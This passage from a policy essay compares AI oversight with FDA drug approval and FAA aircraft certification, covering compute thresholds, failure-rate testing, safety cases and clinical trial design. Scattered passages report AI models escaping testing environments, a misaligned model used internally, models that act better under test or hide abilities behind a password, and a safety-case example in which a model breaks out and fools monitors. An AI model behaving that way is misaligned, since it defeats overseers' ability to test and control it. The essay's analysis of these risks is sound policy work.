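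Most people use a chatbot without anyone in the role of a prescriber. They can ask the same model about a rash, a contract or a piece of malware. The developer does some of a prescriber's work through its usage policy and classifiers, but it knows little about the user and usually earns money when it allows a request. A chatbot's answer may also harm strangers, whereas a bad prescription mostly harms the patient. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos only to selected security partners looks more like restricted prescribing, which is probably the part of the drug system that AI companies could copy most easily.

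### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions in late 2026

Carpenter and Ezell concluded in 2024 that the conditions for approving frontier models might not exist yet but could develop. Two years later, the conditions for approving the companies that build these models are more developed than those for approving the models themselves.

**An identifiable product** is still the weakest of the six. A customer can change a model's risks by fine-tuning it or changing its scaffolding (the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions). Regulators also have to decide which updates need a new approval, as they do for medical devices. Carpenter and Ezell point to a less obvious problem. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, but an incident involving one AI system may reveal little about another that has the same weights and different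 tools.

The condition that firms be identifiable holds for frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American developers at five to ten, and officials knew whom to write to in June. The condition is much weaker for businesses that build products on those models, which often know too little about the underlying model to test it properly.

**Measurable risks.** Testers can check whether a model exploits a real software flaw. They have no comparable way to estimate the probability that a model will escape its developer's control, and they don't have a century of cases to learn from, as the FDA does with liver damage. They also tend to look for harms that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, none of which assumed a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better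 in a test than in use. Officials have not published a pass mark even for cyberattacks, the easiest risk to measure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a policy group, complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on "unspecified criteria".

Outsiders can observe more AI testing than they could in 2024. CAISI sees the models that companies volunteer, and state laws now require the largest developers to publish some results. But a developer can still run a test on its own servers without telling anyone.

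Regulators could learn of frontier training runs from the owners of large data centres, because these runs need so much computing power. Fine-tuning needs far less, and regulators in one country may not see training in another.

Frontier developers are few enough to supervise. Carpenter and Ezell warned that cheaper training methods could change that, and published weights already let many more people modify capable models.

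### One model, three products

Suppose a developer trains a base model, offers it to the public as a chatbot, and sells a coding agent built on it that can edit and run software on customers' servers. A medical software company fine-tunes the same model into a tool that suggests diagnoses from patient records. An official could review the model, each system built on it, each use, or the developer.

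| Unit | What the official would examine | What would escape review |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Abilities common to all three products, such as finding software flaws | The agent's access to customers' servers; anything the fine-tuning changed, including lost refusals |
| System | The chatbot's classifiers, the agent's permissions and the medical tool's altered weights | The developer's own use of the model before any product exists |
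| Use | Whether the medical tool is accurate for the patients it is meant for | A patient who asks the chatbot for a diagnosis; a criminal who uses the agent to break into a network |
| Developer | Testing procedures, protection of the weights, internal use | The medical software company, if it is too small to be covered; the accuracy of its tool |

American law already treats a medical tool differently from a chatbot, even if both give the same patient the same answer. The tool may well need FDA clearance as a device because its maker intends it for diagnosis, while the chatbot needs no clearance because its developer does not claim it is for diagnosis.

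The AI Now Institute argues that FDA-style approval works best for applications, meaning finished products with a known purpose. A reviewer can test whether a diagnostic tool works and compare its benefits with its harms. Nobody can list all the harms of a base model in advance because nobody can foresee all its uses, and developers of general-purpose systems rarely make claims specific enough to test. The institute notes that the FDA oversees suppliers of drug ingredients but concentrates its enforcement on the end product. It would require base-model developers to document their models and training data so that later reviewers could do their jobs. For risks in the base model itself, it suggests looking to financial regulation.

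This is convincing for the diagnostic tool but much less convincing for cyberattacks, because a criminal won't apply for approval of a criminal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers arise in training, where a model might learn to deceive, and that a hospital or bank that buys the model is unlikely to detect them. They also doubt that regulating uses would be less burdensome. A bill Texas legislators considered in 2025 would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

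### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead make the developer the main unit of regulation. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They leave open what the law should require, and say the requirements could range from disclosure to something like the constant inspection of nuclear plants.

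One advantage of approving the company is that officials could address dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable training method poorly, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. It might also have a very capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model with some, which could be more dangerous together than either alone.

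Officials would also no longer have to decide what counts as a new model. The developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. It would separately disclose any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new product.

A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already handle such tricks in banking and labour law, and that the tricks would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. Dangerous capabilities might also spread to cheap models, whose developers would fall below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this, but argue that the biggest developers would need special supervision anyway.

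A well-run company can still train a dangerous model, just as a chartered bank can still make terrible loans. Bank regulators therefore supervise each bank for as long as it stays open. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators on each bank every quarter. Without similar supervision, a licence for AI developers would provide little assurance about their next model.

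Some people who dislike drug-style approval support the idea. The Cato Institute has cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates American securities brokers, as an example of regulation that keeps pace with its industry. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. In the design Lawfare describes, the organisation's rules would legally bind every frontier developer.

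### Compute thresholds

A law that covers only frontier models needs a way to identify them, and legislators have usually chosen training compute. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, so a compute threshold can apply before anyone knows what the model can do. Caputo (2025) explains that such thresholds once worked reasonably well because capability rose fairly predictably with the scale of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and regulators could track the resources companies put into it.

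The 10²⁶ threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research showing that models become especially dangerous at that point, and supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended it as a rough way to capture the next generation of models. The AI Now Institute objected that the same threshold in President Biden's 2023 order was just above the largest model then in operation, so it exempted every model already in use.

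In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such models do better on many tasks when they have more computing power during use, which a threshold based on training compute does not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

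Caputo went further and saw increasing evidence that the pretraining era was ending. That now looks wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in November 2026 from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss (the error in predicting unseen text) had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But this gives little support to the thresholds, because standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, and a regulator who relied on those laws would have expected weaker models than OpenAI got.

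Counting the operations is also difficult. A law has to state whether to count the operations used to generate training data with existing models, and the operations in runs that fail and restart from an earlier point. A covered model might also produce a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if states treat these cases differently, a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes common accounting standards to reduce gaming, and cautions against rules that discourage developers from spending on safety. For example, a developer just under the threshold might skip extra safety training if those operations counted towards its total.

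A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but developers could avoid it by not testing for those capabilities. For now, compute probably works better as one test among several. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. This still exempts a small company with a dangerous model from those duties, but it keeps them from reaching more small companies as computing gets cheaper.

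### Use before release

The choice of what to approve matters less if approval comes only at public release. A drug that fails in trials is usually shelved and harms nobody, but a company may already be using an unreleased model internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a developer that uses a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from the developer's, to build new models or monitor the company's security. The damage might spread to other systems before the developer applied to release anything.

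The Cato Institute refers to recent incidents in which internally deployed models escaped their developers' testing environments. OpenAI disclosed in November that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. An approval requirement that applied only at release would not have prevented that access.

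Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs, some later modifications, or the operation of data centres used for either. Approval before training would come early enough, but officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. The FDA's first gate comes after animal tests and before human trials. Similarly, an AI developer could train a model and test it in isolation, then need approval before connecting it to the company's own code, servers and research. The waiting period Amodei proposed in November is close to this.

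The comparison fails at the next stage, because a drug company tests the same molecule for years, whereas an AI developer may put a series of partly trained versions to work while training continues. An official who had to approve each version would need to be at the company almost all the time, which would make the job much more like bank supervision than drug review.

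## Aircraft certification: failure-rate targets

Aircraft designs change slowly enough for the FAA and the manufacturer to agree in advance on what the manufacturer must prove. This agreement, called the certification basis, comes mostly from published regulations, which can be very specific. *Certified Safe* quotes one that requires a twin-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it reaches 400 feet after takeoff, and another that requires its emergency lights to last at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The certification basis for the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, also included 32 special conditions, one of which covered the stairs between its decks.

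Each requirement must have a means of compliance, such as a test or an analysis. The FAA publishes advisory circulars describing methods it already accepts, though a manufacturer can suggest others. The manufacturer must *show* compliance by running the tests, which can take thousands of flight hours, and explaining how the results satisfy each requirement. The FAA is responsible for *finding* compliance, although it delegates many findings to the manufacturer's own staff. FAA pilots also fly the aircraft to check the manufacturer's flight-test data.

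Test pilots can measure a plane's climb gradient in an afternoon, but not the rate of a failure that should never happen in the life of the fleet, so the FAA handles such failures differently.

### One in a billion

Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations covers most of the equipment and systems on an airliner. It requires a failure to be less likely the worse its effects would be. The advisory circular on this rule, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), attaches numbers to each level of severity:

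| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability | Average per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

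The last figure means one failure per billion flight hours. It applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. So they wanted catastrophic system failures of all kinds to happen less than once in 10 million hours in total. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and limited each to less than once in a billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. It has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe, which is better evidence for the numbers than the original arithmetic.

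To apply the rule, engineers consider what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or went wrong. For each possible catastrophe, they work backwards to the combinations of component failures that could cause it, and estimate its probability from the components' failure rates. Besides meeting the probability target, the design must ensure that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. Engineers also can't use a calculation to dismiss a failure that has happened in practice.

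The FAA also leaves some dangers out of the calculation. It doesn't consider it feasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics, and its definition of external events excludes sabotage. These are the aviation dangers that most resemble the worries about AI. A model working as an agent makes decisions more like a pilot than a mechanical part, and people who want to misuse it can cause failures deliberately, trying different prompts until one works and then reusing it.

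### Two channels and two copies

Suppose an aircraft has two flight-control channels, either of which can fly it alone, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability of losing both in a one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is a tenth of the target.

Suppose that 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a fire or a shared power supply. The probability of losing both is then about 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷, a hundred times worse than the target. The 10⁻¹⁰ from separate failures adds very little to this. A third channel wouldn't help if the same fire destroyed it too. To meet the target with two channels, the manufacturer would have to cut shared causes to about one failure in 10,000.

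The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Engineers look for wires that run too close together, sensors that feed several systems, and maintenance errors that could affect both a system and its backup. They also look for hidden failures, because a backup that has already failed unnoticed can't take over when it is needed.

AI developers often use one model to check another's work. If the checker is a copy with the same weights, it provides weak redundancy, because both copies have any errors the model learned in training, and a prompt that causes a mistake in one will often cause a mistake in the other. The copies may still give different answers, because models usually generate text partly at random, and running them in different data centres protects against a power cut. Even so, under the FAA's rule, they would count as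 one channel unless the developer could show otherwise. Giving the checker different instructions or extra information might help, but the developer would need evidence of how much.

Using a different company's model should be better, but even separately written programs tend to fail together. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes the best-known experiment, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may well fail on the same inputs too.

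Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also show how easily a tester could miss the problem. They use the figures from the example above, in which each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester who ran the system for 100 years would most likely never see a joint failure. The tester might then assume that the versions fail independently and calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

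### What testing can prove

The number of trials limits how low a failure rate testing can demonstrate. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. So after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, but can't claim much more than that.

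For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take a thousand years to fly that many hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that a tester running 10,000 copies at once of a system that meets a similar target should expect to wait 114 years for one failure.

Fixing faults as they turn up is not a practical way to meet aviation's failure-rate targets. Butler and Finelli describe a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed, but on fewer than 0.1% after the sixth. Each remaining bug is rarer and takes longer to find. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet an aviation-style target, and finding the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years. Developers who patch an AI model after each reported failure can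 expect the same pattern, with quick gains at first and little knowledge of the rare failures that remain.

The 3/*n* rule works for AI tasks as well:

| Test tasks without a failure | Failure rate that testers can rule out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 3 million | Above one in a million |
| 3 billion | Above one in a billion |

One failure in a million tasks may still be too many, because a model that handles 10 million tasks a day would fail ten times a day at that rate.

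AI has one advantage over aircraft because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli accept that very high reliability is measurable in principle when tests run much faster than real use, but they point out that deciding whether each result was right can take longer than running the test. Checking whether a program passed is easy, but it's much harder to check whether an agent that spent a day on a company's servers did anything harmful there. Developers can use another model as the judge, but then they need to know whether it shares the first model's blind spots.

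The rule also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of real ones. Attackers choose their prompts deliberately, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use. 300 blocked attempts in a row would support Anthropic's claim that its new Fable classifier stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but they would be little evidence about a technique nobody has tried. Any update that changes the model's behaviour also makes the old results less reliable as evidence.

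A regulator could therefore set numerical limits on common, fairly mild failures, such as wrong answers to medical questions, and test whether a system meets them. It couldn't do this for a catastrophe that should happen less than once in a billion tasks.

### Software approved by process

Aircraft makers had the same problem when computers took over flight controls. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest" (*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*). Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options: lower the target, or stop trying to measure reliability by experiment.

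Aviation regulators largely chose to stop measuring failure rates in complex systems. The FAA accepts that engineers can't test such a system exhaustively, because it has too many possible states, so it allows *development assurance* instead. This is planned and systematic work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished system. For software, the usual standard is DO-178C, published by RTCA, an industry standards body. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety.

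At Level A, engineers start with what the software must do, break this down into detailed requirements, and write code to meet them. They trace each piece of code to a requirement and each requirement to tests. They must justify or remove any code that serves no requirement. They must also show that the tests exercise the logic thoroughly, including that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

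This process does not produce a failure rate for the software. The FAA has confidence in the software because the engineers worked carefully and similar software has a long service record. The method also depends on correct requirements, because careful programmers can write code that does exactly what a bad requirement asks. This happened with the 737 MAX software that relied on a single sensor.

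Tracing doesn't work for a learned model. Engineers could trace all of the program that runs a language model, which is fairly short, but the behaviour comes mostly from billions of weights that nobody wrote to meet a requirement. An engineer can't point to the weights that make a model refuse to help with a cyberattack, and those weights also help it do unrelated things. Measuring how much of the program the tests have exercised is also nearly meaningless. In a simple neural network, one input passes through every weight, so a single test would count as complete coverage. Researchers can trace some behaviours inside models, but they are far from being able to explain what every weight is for.

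### Machine learning on board

The FAA acknowledges on its machine learning *Technical Discipline* page that assuring the safety of machine-learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing new methods. It separates *learned* AI, which stays fixed while in use, from *learning* AI, which keeps adapting. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA warns that a system that keeps adapting may get worse and lose some of its initial safety. Fixed systems are easier to assess, but their developers may still want to update them often. In a passage quoted by Unmanned Airspace, the FAA explains that data from service can show where a system needs fixing, but that developers can't update the system faster than they can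 show each new version is safe.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further, publishing detailed draft specifications for comment on 10 November 2025. It wants evidence that a system works safely within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions it is designed for. A system that recognises runways from camera images might have a domain limited by light, weather and type of runway. EASA expects developers to test robustness, monitor performance and control changes. It also expects them to show that they chose and labelled their training data properly and that the data represent real conditions. Approval still depends on the development process, but much of the scrutiny moves from the code to the data.

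EASA's draft covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Frontier models are generative and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, so the draft offers no way to approve one for use in a cockpit. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. How to certify even simpler systems with confidence is still uncertain, according to *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024.

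The FAA, which some people propose as a model for regulating AI, hasn't worked out how to approve AI in aircraft. Approving a chatbot is harder than approving an aircraft system that only detects runways, because the chatbot has no declared domain.

### A type certificate for AI models

*Certified Safe* has the most detailed attempt to adapt type certification to AI. Its author, Salvador, imagines a Federal AI Administration that would oversee each large model from planning to use:

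| Stage | What happens | What the developer needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The developer consults the regulator and reports how much computing power it will use | A compute report; only models above 10²⁶ operations continue |
| Before training | It describes the model, the training schedule, expected capabilities, safety measures and security | A training authorisation |
| Training | It tests intermediate versions while the two sides write the certification basis and the test plan | Both documents and a finished model |
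| Showing and finding | The developer runs the agreed tests and the regulator checks them | A deployment card listing permitted uses, and instructions for continued safety |
| After release | The developer retests the model and reports incidents, and officials inspect its sites | Continued compliance; the regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate |

The training authorisation has no real equivalent in aviation, because a half-built aircraft isn't dangerous and is hard to steal. The developer would have to predict how capable the model will be at several points during training. If the model were much more capable than predicted, the regulator could require better security or pause the training. Salvador gives the example of a model that matches the best existing ones a third of the way through training. Developers would have a reason to predict honestly, since overestimating would mean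 paying for unnecessary security and underestimating would risk a pause.

To save time, the regulator and the developer would write the certification basis during the months of training. They could also add special conditions as they learned more. For example, if early tests suggested that the model could browse the web by itself, they might require it to obey robots.txt files, which list the pages on a website that automated visitors should avoid.

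During the final tests, officials would have full access to the model and could secretly choose which experiments to repeat. Testers would also have to try to draw out the model's worst behaviour, using any method its users would have.

Salvador doesn't list the requirements that a model would have to meet. The list should be testable, specific and complete, but these aims conflict. Very specific requirements can miss important dangers while looking reassuring, so Salvador suggests that early versions might rely more on general principles. That would give officials much more discretion than they have when checking whether an aircraft meets a required climb gradient.

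Salvador grades 12 practical difficulties and rates five as "deep", meaning that approval can't succeed without much more work on them. Two of the five, discussed earlier, are that compute thresholds become outdated and that the United States could lose its lead because of delays. The other three are more specific to certification.

When aviation regulators write the certification basis, the set of requirements an aircraft must meet, they already know many of the dangers from decades of accidents. For example, they require that a flight attendant be able to enter the cockpit if the pilots collapse. AI regulators have no such record, and dangers might combine in ways that a list of separate requirements doesn't cover.

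Even with a good list, developers may have no reliable experiment to show that they comply with some of the items. For rocket launches, the FAA limits the expected number of casualties from certain hazards to 0.0001. Salvador sees no way to calculate a comparable figure for most AI risks, but leaves open whether a regulator needs one.

A developer could use a model without authorisation by getting one model approved and releasing another, or by copying a model for internal use as soon as training ended. Researchers have shown that a developer can train a model to hide its abilities unless the user enters a password, so the model might look weaker in official tests than it is. Salvador suggests protecting whistleblowers and using technical checks to confirm the model's identity.

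The first two difficulties are fundamental, because type certification depends on an agreed list and on tests that settle each item. Without that list and those tests, the scheme would have the stages and paperwork of the FAA's process but not what makes an FAA certificate informative. It would still be useful, because officials would see a model before its release and could insist on security before there was anything to steal. But the timetable already looks dated. Salvador assumed a new generation of models every one to two years, and by 2026 developers were releasing new models every few months.

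### Safety cases

The safety case is the part of aviation practice most likely to carry over to AI. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The FAA asks for something similar when no single test can show that a requirement is met. Engineers also use safety cases for submarines, railways and air traffic control. They often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the smaller claims that support it below, and the evidence at the bottom.

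For a model that a developer wants to use internally, the main claim might be that it won't cause serious harm by escaping the company's control. Three smaller claims could support this:

- The model isn't capable of breaking out of its restricted environment.
- If it tried, the restrictions would hold.
- If they failed, monitors would notice in time for staff to stop it.

The developer would then have to give evidence for each claim, and a reviewer could attack the weakest one.

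This suits AI better than a failure-rate target because the developer doesn't need to measure a one-in-a-billion probability, trace any weights, or have a complete list of requirements that applies to every model. The developer does have to write down its assumptions, so that reviewers can see which ones may no longer hold for a new model.

OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it said it now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and before release. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the systems that contain them. These models may well find weaknesses that people would miss, but a safety case that relied on their results would also need evidence that they were trying their best and reporting what they found.

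Shared causes are as much of a problem here as in flight controls, because one mistaken estimate of the model's capabilities could undermine all three claims in the example. If the model is more capable than its developer thinks, it may be able to break out, defeat the restrictions and fool the monitors.

Some researchers have proposed giving each claim in a safety case a probability and combining these probabilities into an overall figure. If the main claim depends on ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, there is about a 90% chance that all ten are true. For AI, the individual probabilities would often be little more than guesses, and the overall figure could look much more scientific than it is.

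The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod in the years before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people involved in the safety case had missed dangers they should have caught, largely because they already assumed the aircraft was safe.

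An AI developer that has finished a model while a rival is about to release one has at least as much reason to assume the same. A sceptical reviewer can help, but only with enough access to find the gaps and the authority to refuse approval. OpenAI adopted safety cases voluntarily, and it can use or release a model without a regulator accepting its safety case.

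## Drug approval: staged trials in people

Chemists can make a molecule exactly as planned and still not know what it will do to a patient, because nobody designed the human body. So although the FAA accepts careful development in place of results for flight software, the FDA can't do the same for drugs. It requires experiments on people, and limits how many people a drug can reach while its effects are uncertain. AI developers also learn much of what a model does by trying it.

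### Permission to test

In the 30 days before a first human trial may begin, FDA staff check the animal results, the manufacturing details and the protocol (the trial's written plan). The FDA's *Step 3* lists grounds for a clinical hold, including unreasonable risk to volunteers, unqualified investigators, misleading material for participants and too little information about the risks. Holds are rare, and staff more often send comments to improve the trial. The sponsor must also report serious side effects as they appear, so the agency can stop a trial that is already under way.

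| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Learn more about side effects and plan Phase 3 | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works and look for less common side effects | About 25–30% |

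On these figures, 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, found a similar overall rate for 2011 to 2020, though in its data more drugs failed in Phase 1 and fewer in Phase 3. More than three quarters of the drugs in the FDA's figures fail by the end of Phase 2, by which point at most several hundred people have taken each one. Most failed drugs therefore never reach a patient outside a trial.

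Even Phase 3 trials are too small to find rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, by the 3/*n* rule. This is one reason the FDA may ask for more studies after approval.

### Chance, bias and 1,800 patients

Many patients get better without treatment, and some feel better just because a doctor has given them something. To measure what a drug adds, investigators randomly assign patients to the drug or to a control treatment, such as a placebo. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Where possible, trials also use blinding, which means that neither the patients nor the investigators know who got which treatment.

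Before they see any results, the investigators also choose the primary endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeded. Otherwise a sponsor could measure 20 outcomes and report the best one. If the drug did nothing and the outcomes were independent, the probability that at least one would look significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Even a well-run trial can produce a wrong result by chance, either a false positive (type I error), where a useless drug looks effective, or a false negative (type II error), where a real effect is missed. The significance level limits the risk of a false positive, usually to 5%, or 2.5% if only errors in the drug's favour count. *Power* is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size, so a trial with 90% power has a 10% risk of missing that effect.

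Suppose that 10% of patients with a heart condition die within a year, and a sponsor hopes its drug will reduce this to 7%. With 5% significance and 90% power, the number of patients needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,800

The 1.96 and 1.28 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two error rates. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last bracket is the difference the sponsor wants to detect. Because that difference is squared, small effects need very large trials. If only 1% of patients died without the drug and it still prevented 30% of the deaths, the trial would need nearly 20,000 people per group. If 0.1% died, it would need nearly 200,000.

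### From two trials to one

For decades the FDA generally expected two trials, although a 1997 law let it accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, February 2026) announced that one trial would be the default. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for biological products, but both have since left those posts.

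The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft published in June, describes two ways to rely on one trial to show that a drug works. A sponsor can combine the trial with strong confirmatory evidence, usually from trials of the same drug in a related disease or of similar drugs. The sponsor can also run a single highly persuasive trial, with an endpoint such as death or irreversible harm, and support it with evidence from the earlier phases. FDA staff may still recommend a second trial, for example when the first leaves out some of the people likely to take the drug.

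The change is smaller than it sounds, because more than half of the 49 new medicines that came to market in 2020 had just one pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. Kaplan found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (2026) that the most common number of studies per approval has been one since 2017.

Prasad and Makary accept that a second trial reduces false positives. If a drug does nothing, one trial will wrongly favour it 250 times in 10,000, and two will both do so only about 6 times. They argue that this matters less now that developers understand how their drugs work and seldom test inert substances. How much less depends on the share of candidates that really work. Suppose sponsors bring 1,000 drugs to Phase 3, and each trial has 90% power:

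| Drugs that really work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 2.7% | Under 0.1% |

The FDA's draft says the usual 2.5% limit on false positives may not be strict enough for a single trial when scientists don't understand the disease and the drug's mechanism well. Few drug mechanisms are as poorly understood as the workings of a large AI model, so a regulator who applied the same reasoning to AI would ask for more evidence than usual.

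The table relies on the assumption that the two trials fail independently, which also caused trouble with the two flight-control channels. Two trials with the same flawed design can both mislead, so the FDA says in its draft that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive. Prasad and Makary argue that one sound trial is better than several poor ones. That is a good argument for better trials, but a second trial with a different design could still expose a flaw nobody noticed in the first. The main drawbacks of a second trial are the extra years and the cost, which Prasad and Makary put at $30 million to $150 million per trial.

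European regulators are more cautious. In September, leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

### Surrogate endpoints and aducanumab

Waiting for patients to die or decline can take years, so some trials use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. The FDA can grant ordinary approval based on a surrogate if research has validated it as a predictor of benefit. For serious diseases, it can also grant *accelerated approval* based on a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit. The sponsor then normally has to confirm the benefit in a later trial.

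This worked for imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Prasad and Makary point to a dramatic change in national mortality as doctors adopted the drug.

The process went badly with aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The drug clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen ran two Phase 3 trials of identical design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. After more data came in, one trial showed that patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the positive trial could serve as the main evidence of effectiveness. None voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain.

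The FDA granted the drug accelerated approval anyway in June 2021, because it cleared amyloid. Officials had told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate, and three advisers resigned. About a third of patients on the high dose developed brain swelling, mostly without symptoms. Biogen had about nine years to confirm that the drug helped, but in January 2024 it announced it would drop the drug and end the confirmatory trial.

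Amyloid may still be a useful surrogate. Lecanemab, another drug that clears it, slowed decline by 27% in an 18-month trial of about 1,800 patients and won full approval in 2023. Aducanumab's approval was a problem because the FDA relied on amyloid reduction after two trials had already measured the benefit directly and produced conflicting results.

Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants such approval. Sponsors must report their progress about every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. In its June 2026 draft guidance, the FDA prefers clinical endpoints "when feasible". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests this could foreshadow a wider change in accelerated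 approval.

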